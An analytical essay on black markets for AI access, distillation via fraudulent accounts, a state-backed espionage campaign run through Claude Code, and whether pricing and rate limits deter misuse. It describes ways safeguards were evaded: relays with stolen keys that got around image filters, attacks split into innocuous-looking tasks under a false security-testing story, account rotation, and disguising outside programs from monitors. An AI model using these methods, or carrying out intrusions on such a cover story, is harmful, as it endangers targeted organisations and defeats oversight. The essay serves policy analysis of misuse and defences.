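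The clearest account of a market in stolen API keys comes from a lawsuit. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reported that Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that somebody was using its customers' Azure OpenAI Service keys to generate illicit content. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites.

That December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into three groups. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels. Users made images with the tools, many of them sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

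The providers ran relay servers. A user sent a request to the relay, which passed it to Microsoft with a stolen key attached, so it seemed to come from a legitimate customer. The tools also helped users get around the filters on images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images this way. It also describes relays for Google's cloud and for several other companies' AI services, so a user who lost access to one company's models could probably have moved to another's.

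A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network depended on. Members started blaming one another, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. One sender claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users. The sender may have had reason to exaggerate, but even a few hundred users would have made the relay a considerable business.

Three of the people in the amended complaint used the stolen access but, as far as Microsoft could tell, made nothing that broke its rules. Microsoft doesn't explain why they did it, but they may have wanted to use the models cheaply. If so, high prices send people with harmless purposes to the black market, where their money helps pay for the relays that attackers use.

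### Resold access

Some resellers steal keys, while others open accounts under false names, pay for them with real or stolen cards, and charge other people to use them. They can easily find customers in countries where an AI company doesn't sell its models. Anthropic, for example, offers no commercial access to Claude in China.

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. Such work can help develop vaccines, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. But the combination of this research and a military setting worried the company enough to investigate further.

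The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. Its operators sent the traffic through servers in the United States and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content. For their own programming, they used Claude through grey-market resellers and accounts under false names. They also built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

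Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operators returned within days. Within weeks they were developing the platform on consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. The same people had used resellers, business access and subscriptions in one spring. An API-only or subscription-only release would have closed one of these routes, but they could have looked for another.

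A reseller also makes its customers look like one user. Anthropic investigated an account and found that it was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated people, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had used Opus 5 to draft an entire application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. Anthropic could ban the account, but it had no verified identity for the person who wrote the application.

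Resellers can supply large commercial frauds too. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that promised human company, but Claude played most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 users and produced about 2.36 million messages. The studio got access through API resellers that could replace accounts as Anthropic banned them. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play because it didn't show the payments or the false promise.

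Customers of these services also take a risk. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted access to Claude but supplied a different model. Its software stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group then sold to other resellers.

### Copying models through thousands of accounts

The largest cases by volume involve distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese companies had obtained over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

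That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could pass for busy customers. The companies bought access from proxy services that spread requests across the API and cloud platforms. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with unrelated ones from other customers.

Anthropic detected the campaigns by looking across accounts. Tens of thousands of requests were variations of the same prompt, aimed at the same few abilities, especially coding and tool use. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

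The fraudsters most often set up accounts through programs for education, security research and start-ups, so Anthropic tightened its checks on those programs. The same programs serve the customers that supporters of wide access most want to help with free or cheap usage.

The February disclosure didn't stop the copying. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic made these attributions itself and hasn't published enough data for outsiders to repeat the analysis. It also uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

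Some companies reduced or eliminated their need for accounts. MiniMax set up a reselling service behind a shell company, apparently to record customers' conversations with American models. SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors. A buyer of such records never sends Anthropic a request, so Anthropic can't charge the buyer or verify its identity.

Safeguards did make a difference in one case. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the model's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection.

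### The espionage campaign through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

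People chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. They told Claude they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the system kept track of the whole attack.

Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing a way to exploit it, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down, such as reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

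At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) The sustained activity eventually exposed the group. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

Claude Code works with either a subscription or an API key, and Anthropic didn't disclose which the group used. Several requests a second would soon exhaust one subscriber's allowance, but the group had more than one account. The campaign is good evidence that agents can do most of the work in an attack, but it provides very little evidence about whether an API is more dangerous than a subscription.

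Claude had no way to check the group's cover story that it worked for a security firm. Anthropic's later verification programme is meant to check such claims.

### What the requests cost and what they can earn

At Fable 5.2's prices, 1,000 requests with 5,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output each cost

(5 × $8) + (2 × $40) = $120

or slightly more than a month of Anthropic's Max plan. Whether that deters anyone depends on what the requests can earn.

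The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked hotel booking platforms wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, either from the victim or from buyers. If such an attack took 100,000 requests and cost $12,000, getting $1.5 million for the data of one victim in 125 would cover the cost of the tokens. Agents often send a long history with every request, which raises the cost. With 100,000 input tokens per request, the same attack would cost $88,000 before any discount for cached input, and the criminal would need to get $1.5 million for the data of one victim in 17. That is a noticeable expense, but an attacker can limit it by starting small and spending more only on the intrusions that go well.

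Cost should deter a government even less, because espionage doesn't have to make a profit and $88,000 is a modest sum for a state that already employs people to break into foreign networks.

Copying a model at these prices is expensive, but a large company could afford it. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would cost about $1.9 million at 12 cents each, and Alibaba's 151 million would cost about $18 million. If each answer included 10,000 tokens of reasoning and text, Alibaba's bill would rise to about $66 million. Alibaba could afford that, though a small start-up couldn't, and it is far less than Anthropic spent developing the abilities being copied. These aren't estimates of what anyone paid, because the campaigns used other Claude models.

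Price matters more when each request earns very little. If each message on the dating apps used 2,000 tokens of input and 50 of output, the 2.36 million messages would have cost about $42,500 with Fable 5.2, or $1.70 for each of the 25,000 users. With GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1 and $6 per million tokens, they would have cost about $5,400, or 22 cents per user. If the studio earned an average of $1 per user in those two weeks, it would have lost money with Fable and made a good profit with Luna. A high price would deter the studio from using the strongest model, but it didn't need that model for this fraud.

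An operation can be so small that the price of the model doesn't deter it. One person in Bangladesh used a program to generate at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 false news stories in 100 batches, and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. If each batch took 1,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, all of them together would cost about $21 with Fable 5.2.

Anthropic points out that AI reduces the labour an attack requires, so criminals can profitably attack victims who previously weren't worth the effort. This gives supporters of high prices their best argument, because charging more for tokens restores some of the cost of an attack. If an attack on a small shop has a one in twenty chance of earning $500, it is worth $25 on average, and no rational criminal would spend $120 on it. High prices therefore give small shops some protection, but they do almost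 nothing for banks and hospitals, which can pay much larger ransoms.

A high price also affects every customer, whereas a classifier mainly affects those who make suspicious requests. Anthropic's biology classifiers confined one researcher's work on dangerous bird flu to two of the company's weakest models, while customers doing translation or bookkeeping paid nothing extra. A price high enough to have the same effect on a well-funded laboratory would drive away most honest customers.

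### When somebody else pays

These calculations assume that attackers pay for their own tokens. At 5,000 requests a day, a month on Fable 5.2 would cost $18,000. The French-speaking activist might well have found that too expensive, since they published the stolen data and apparently earned nothing from it. But they used stolen keys, so the keys' owners were billed. Price is most likely to deter people with little money, who also have the strongest reason to steal keys.

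Such attackers can be dangerous even if they lack technical skill. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a year of attacks that used AI and questioned whether technical sophistication shows how dangerous an attacker is. The activist, working alone, broke into more organisations than many teams could have a few years ago.

For an attacker who uses disposable accounts, the cost of each exchange is roughly

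(cost of an account ÷ exchanges before the ban) + whatever the attacker really pays for tokens

In the February campaigns, an account averaged about 670 exchanges. If a fake account costs $5 to set up, it adds less than a cent to the cost of each exchange. If stricter identity checks raised the setup cost to $500, it would add about 75 cents, six times the 12 cents for tokens. Faster detection has the same effect, since banning a $50 account after 67 exchanges instead of 670 raises the setup cost per exchange from about 7 cents to 75. An AI company can therefore make misuse much more expensive without raising its prices if its checks are hard to evade and it finds bad accounts quickly.

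Resellers weaken both measures. A reseller who spends $500 on a convincing account and shares it among twelve customers needs only about $42 from each to recover the cost. Identity checks can also fail. The criminal who attacked the hotel platforms ran fake verification pages that passed a victim's documents to the real identity check and then captured the approved session. Anthropic now asks users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and bans those who can't. This catches a reseller who has only invented names, but not one who has bought a real customer's login.

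Metered billing does help against theft in one way, because the owner of the stolen key gets the bill. If the contract-checking firm normally spends $3,000 a month and a thief adds 1,000 requests a day at 12 cents each, its monthly bill rises to $6,600. The firm will probably notice, and a spending limit could stop the thief sooner. A large bank might not notice an extra $3,600. If the thief divided the requests among the keys of thirty small firms, as the French-speaking activist's program did, the firms wouldn't notice either, because each would pay only $4 more a day. Only the provider could see that the same kind of request was coming from all thirty.

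## Flat fees, metering and scarce computing capacity

Extra requests on a stolen API key appear on the owner's bill, but extra use of a subscription usually doesn't. Unless the subscriber has turned on usage credits, the AI company pays for all use up to the plan's limit. A flat fee can therefore cover the company's costs only if light users subsidize heavy ones.

### Why agents strain a flat fee

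Suppose that 100 people each pay $100 a month. Serving 90 of them costs the company $40 each, nine cost $150 each, and one costs $5,000. The total cost is $9,950, so the company roughly breaks even. If one of the light users starts running agents as heavily as the most expensive customer, the total rises to $14,910, and the company loses $4,910 on $10,000 of revenue.

Someone typing into a chat window is unlikely to cost that much. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) says a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests and run tests continuously.

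Anthropic had this problem by July 2025. In an announcement that software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the company said that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". If that means at least $20,000 at API prices, the usage equalled the monthly fees of at least 100 such subscribers, though it presumably cost Anthropic less. The company added weekly limits to its existing five-hour ones and expected the new limits to affect less than 5 per cent of subscribers. In an email to customers, copied in the Hacker News forum discussion *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, it also complained of people sharing accounts, reselling access and running Claude around the clock.

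Computing capacity can run short even when every customer pays enough, because a request needs chips at the moment it arrives. In March 2026 Anthropic made five-hour allowances run out faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, without changing the weekly limits. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that about 7 per cent of users would reach limits they wouldn't have reached before. A subscriber could avoid the change by running a long job in the evening.

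Metering makes customers pay for the computing they use. Companies can find this expensive too. According to Axios, ServiceNow and Uber had spent their AI token budgets for the whole year by mid-May. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains how individuals can limit their monthly spending. They can also choose automatic top-ups, which make it easier to keep spending.

Metering also discourages experiments, which was Mollick's objection to taking Fable 5 off subscriptions. On a flat fee, any allowance left at the end of the week is wasted, so subscribers have a reason to experiment with it. This helps them learn, but it also encourages them to run low-value jobs on chips that someone else needs.

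### Fable 5's changing terms

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The restricted Mythos Preview had cost $25 and $125, according to Quartz (2026). API customers and companies on usage-based Enterprise plans had full access to Fable from the first day.

Anthropic included Fable in its Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans at no extra cost until 22 June. From 23 June it planned to make subscribers buy usage credits for the model, and to put the model back in the plans once the company had enough capacity.

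Anthropic's stated reason was that it expected demand "to be very high, and difficult to predict". In the same announcement, it cited misuse as the reason for Fable's classifiers, the 30-day retention rule and the restrictions on Mythos 5, but it didn't connect misuse with the subscription terms. The terms also make a safety motive unlikely. A company worried about what subscribers might do with Fable would hardly have given it to them free for two weeks, and would have had more reason to restrict the API, where automation is easier.

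The planned removal date passed while the government's export-control order was keeping Fable offline. When the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic again included it in paid plans, but subscribers could spend no more than half their weekly allowance on it. This arrangement was meant to end on 7 July. Anthropic moved the date to 12 July and then to 19 July, according to the technology site Noqta.

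Meredith (2026), in *Claude’s new pricing could change how we pay for AI*, wrote that Claude users were the first to experience a pricing model that could spread. Willison wrote that people were losing sleep trying to make the most of Fable before it left their plans. Such a deadline is awkward for a company short of computing capacity because it encourages people to use as much as they can at the same time.

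From 20 July, Max plans and premium Team seats included Fable 5 on a lasting basis, still for up to half of the weekly limit. Pro subscribers and users with standard Team seats had to use credits for it. Anthropic gave a one-time credit of $100 to each eligible Pro subscriber and $100 per standard seat to Team customers, up to $2,500 per organisation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*, customers had to claim the credits by 2 August and spend them by 17 September, and could use them on any model.

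The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported that the new terms were less generous than they looked, because a temporary 50 per cent increase in weekly limits was ending the same day. Ending the increase would have cut the limits by a third. But Anthropic extended the increase, which applied to Claude Code, until 31 August, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*.

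Anthropic has kept the July arrangement for Fable 5.1 and 5.2, without another $100 for Pro subscribers.

### Capacity and competition

Between Fable's launch and the July decision, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) thought Sol was clearly in the same class as Fable and that this was a reason for the extension to 19 July. On the day of that extension, an OpenAI manager announced that the company was temporarily removing the five-hour limit from Plus, Business and Pro plans and making Sol use less of the allowance. Willison thought OpenAI was winning users simply because nobody knew how long Fable would stay in Anthropic's plans.

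Six days later, Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that competition from Sol, and perhaps from the Chinese model Kimi 3, had made the original plan unworkable. Few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription that didn't include the company's best model.

The Decoder also gave competition as the likely reason, and said Sol performed similarly to Fable at a third of the cost. Sol's list prices were half of Fable's for input and three-fifths for output, so the cost figure can be right only if Sol also used fewer tokens for the same work.

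Anthropic continued to attribute the changes to limited computing capacity. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) reported that demand had been higher than expected and that Anthropic had widened access as more computing power became available. Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to put Fable back in its plans, so the July decision doesn't prove that its original explanation was false.

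The two explanations are also compatible. An AI company can use its chips to serve customers or to train new models, so whether it has enough for subscribers depends partly on how much it is willing to reduce training. Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to do this to serve Fable. If OpenAI was taking its customers, Anthropic had a stronger reason to do so. Willison and The Decoder infer this from the timing and don't cite anyone inside the company, but the inference is reasonable.

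### What a subscription buys

An agent session with 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens costs $24 on Fable 5.2 without any discount for cached input. At Fable 5's prices, the same session costs

(2 × $10) + (0.2 × $50) = $30

Caching can reduce this a great deal, because an agent often sends the same files and history again with each request. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads from the cache. If 90 per cent of the input comes from there, the session costs $1.60 for new input, $0.36 for cached input and $8 for output, or $9.96 altogether. (This leaves out any charge for storing the text in the cache.)

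The table shows how many such sessions a customer could buy at API rates for the price of a subscription:

| Monthly fee | Fable 5, no caching | Fable 5.2, no caching | Fable 5.2, 90% cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| $100 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 10.0 |
| $200 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 20.1 |

The $100 July credit would therefore have covered three uncached sessions on Fable 5, with $10 left over. That was enough to test the model on a few large jobs, but it was a poor substitute for regular use.

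The number of sessions a subscription allows is harder to calculate. Anthropic gives its weekly limits only as multiples, with Max allowing five times as much as Pro and Ultra ten times, and doesn't say how many tokens that means. How quickly a subscriber reaches the limit depends on the model, the length of the chats and the size of the files. Anthropic may also impose further limits "to manage capacity". A Max subscriber who uses Fable for more than four uncached sessions a month gets more than $100 worth of use at API prices, but can't tell in advance whether the plan will allow that many.

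OpenAI estimates that Plus subscribers can send up to 45 GPT-6 Astra messages per five-hour allowance. A short message with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output cost 7 cents at that model's API prices, so 45 of them would have cost $3.15. A subscriber who used seven such allowances in a month would have received about $22 worth of messages for $20. This calculation uses the top of OpenAI's range, and the weekly limit might reduce the total, but it suggests that a subscriber can recover the fee without running agents all night.

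A light user may be better off with metering. Ten short questions a day to Fable 5.2, at 5.6 cents each, cost $16.80 over 30 days. An API customer pays only that, while a Pro subscriber pays it on top of the $20 fee, because Anthropic lets people spend usage credits only while they have a paid plan. The fee also gives the subscriber access to Opus and the other smaller models.

Heavier users can buy credits on Pro or move to Max, which costs $80 a month more. Three uncached Fable 5.2 sessions cost $72 in credits and four cost $96, so Max becomes cheaper at four sessions a month, provided its allowance covers them all. With 90 per cent of the input cached, Max becomes cheaper at nine sessions.

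Lower token prices don't necessarily help subscribers. Notebookcheck's *Claude Fable 5.1 is not included in your Pro subscription* pointed out that Anthropic's cheaper cache reads for that model didn't change the monthly fees. Fable 5.1 also defaulted to medium effort in the browser but high effort in Claude Code. Medium effort uses less of the allowance but may produce a less thorough answer. Users who knew about the setting could change it.

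Anthropic has made the comparison even harder by adding API credits to its subscriptions. Since October, Max has come with $100 a month in credits and Ultra with $200. A developer who would have spent $100 a month on the API anyway gets the Max app free, but someone who uses only the app doesn't benefit, because the credits don't pay for extra use inside Claude.

### Outside software on a subscriber's login

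OpenClaw is an open-source agent that works with models from different companies. Some Claude subscribers used it with their flat-fee plans. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* gives a first-hand account of relying on it every day, on a Max subscription, for coding, reviewing documents, reorganising files and writing summaries.

A subscription used through an outside program is something like an API with a flat fee. The program can supply its own instructions and tools and run unattended, but the five-hour and weekly limits still apply. A company that sets those limits for people who chat during the day can lose a lot of money on a program that uses up every allowance.

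Anthropic ended this use on 4 April 2026. In an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*, it told subscribers that their limits would no longer cover "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw". (A harness is the software that gives a model instructions and tools.) Subscribers could still use Claude with these programs if they paid for the usage, and Anthropic gave them a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription. According to Forrester, Anthropic cited limited capacity and the need to put its main products first in the email.

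The change was expensive for heavy users. A Forrester writer found the assistant would cost $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days, and considered that unacceptable. The Next Web (2026) reported cost increases of up to 50 times. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

In May Anthropic announced a compromise. From 15 June, subscribers would have one allowance for Anthropic's own apps and a separate monthly credit for outside programs and scripts. The credit would be $20 on Pro and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans, according to Zed, whose code editor can run Claude Code. Once it ran out, subscribers would pay API rates. The Decoder called the change less generous than it sounded, because use by outside programs and scripts had previously counted against heavily subsidised subscription limits.

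On 15 June Anthropic paused the plan. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* explains that, for now, outside apps, automated runs of Claude Code and programs built with the company's agent toolkit all draw on the ordinary subscription limits. An October update kept this arrangement for people who sign in with their Claude plan.

However, Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids developers from offering a Claude login in their own applications or sending their users' requests through subscription accounts. They are supposed to use API keys instead. A platform may host an unmodified copy of Claude Code and let each user sign in personally, as long as it doesn't collect the logins or resell the usage. Anthropic also says that its advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage". A subscriber can therefore use an outside program that runs Claude Code, but the rules for programs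 that replace it are harder to reconcile with the support page.

OpenAI tried to attract the customers Anthropic had annoyed. When Anthropic announced its May plan, Altman offered new business customers two months of free Codex, according to Axios. Codex is OpenAI's own coding agent, so the offer didn't settle what else subscribers could run on their ChatGPT logins. Running an outside agent on one's own work may comply with OpenAI's rules for its Pro plans, although the ban on extracting data automatically could cover some agents. The two announcements differed more clearly in price, since Anthropic proposed to meter automated use while OpenAI offered some of it for free.

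These rules affect safety because a login identifies the account but doesn't reliably identify the program using it. An outside program can replace the instructions and tools in the company's own app. If a monitoring system classifies the program's requests as a person typing in Claude Code, it may treat thousands of automated attempts at misuse as heavy but ordinary programming.

Charging more for outside programs could lead more users to disguise them as the official app. Suppose the official app draws on a flat-fee allowance, while OpenClaw, an outside program, costs $30 a day. A user could then save $900 a month by making OpenClaw's requests look like the app's. If one allowance covered both, the user would have much less reason to disguise OpenClaw, but the company would have to serve more automated work for the same fee.

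API keys remove most of the temptation to disguise one program as another, because the price doesn't depend on which program sends the request. A developer can also use a different key for each program, which makes their traffic easier to separate. But a monitor needs to know more than which program sent a request. Claude Code can run from a script, so a request from Anthropic's own unmodified software doesn't show that a person was present.

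### Is price a safety measure?

Anthropic does not seem to set its prices mainly to prevent misuse. If it did, one would expect it to charge more for its most dangerous models and for long automated jobs. But Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, cost the same as Fable 5 and less than half as much as the preview before it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 75 per cent and expected heavy agent work to become up to 45 per cent cheaper. It then cut the main token prices by a fifth with Fable 5.2.

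The 90-per-cent-cached session that costs $9.96 on Fable 5.2 would have cost $13.80 on Fable 5. Cheaper computing or stronger competition could explain these cuts. Safety would be a strange reason for them, because long agent sessions are useful to people attacking networks as well as to programmers.

Rationing can still improve safety when a company adopts it for other reasons. A weekly limit slows down anyone who has stolen a subscriber's login and reduces what a reseller can earn. Suppose a $200 subscription allows $2,000 worth of use at API prices. A reseller who sells all of it at half price takes in $1,000 and makes $800 after paying for the account. If a tighter limit reduces the usable amount to $400, the reseller takes in $200, which only covers the cost of the account. Anthropic's 2025 email mentioned resale among its reasons for weekly limits, so the company did intend this effect.

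The subsidy in a flat fee lets resellers undercut the company. At ordinary API prices, a reseller who pays for the tokens would lose money by doing so, and has to rely on theft, free credits or customers who can't buy directly. Moving all heavy use to metered billing would therefore remove one source of cheap black-market access, but Forrester's author would then have to pay hundreds of dollars a month to review documents.

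A company can also base its usage limits on what it knows about a customer. Anthropic removes the five-hour limit on Ultra only for verified accounts, while the weekly limit remains. Anthropic doesn't explain why on its plan page, but the check is sensible because an account that can use a week's allowance in one burst would be valuable to a reseller or thief. OpenAI's temporary removal of its own five-hour limit in July applied to every Plus, Business and Pro plan, so someone using a fraudulent account could benefit as much as an honest subscriber.
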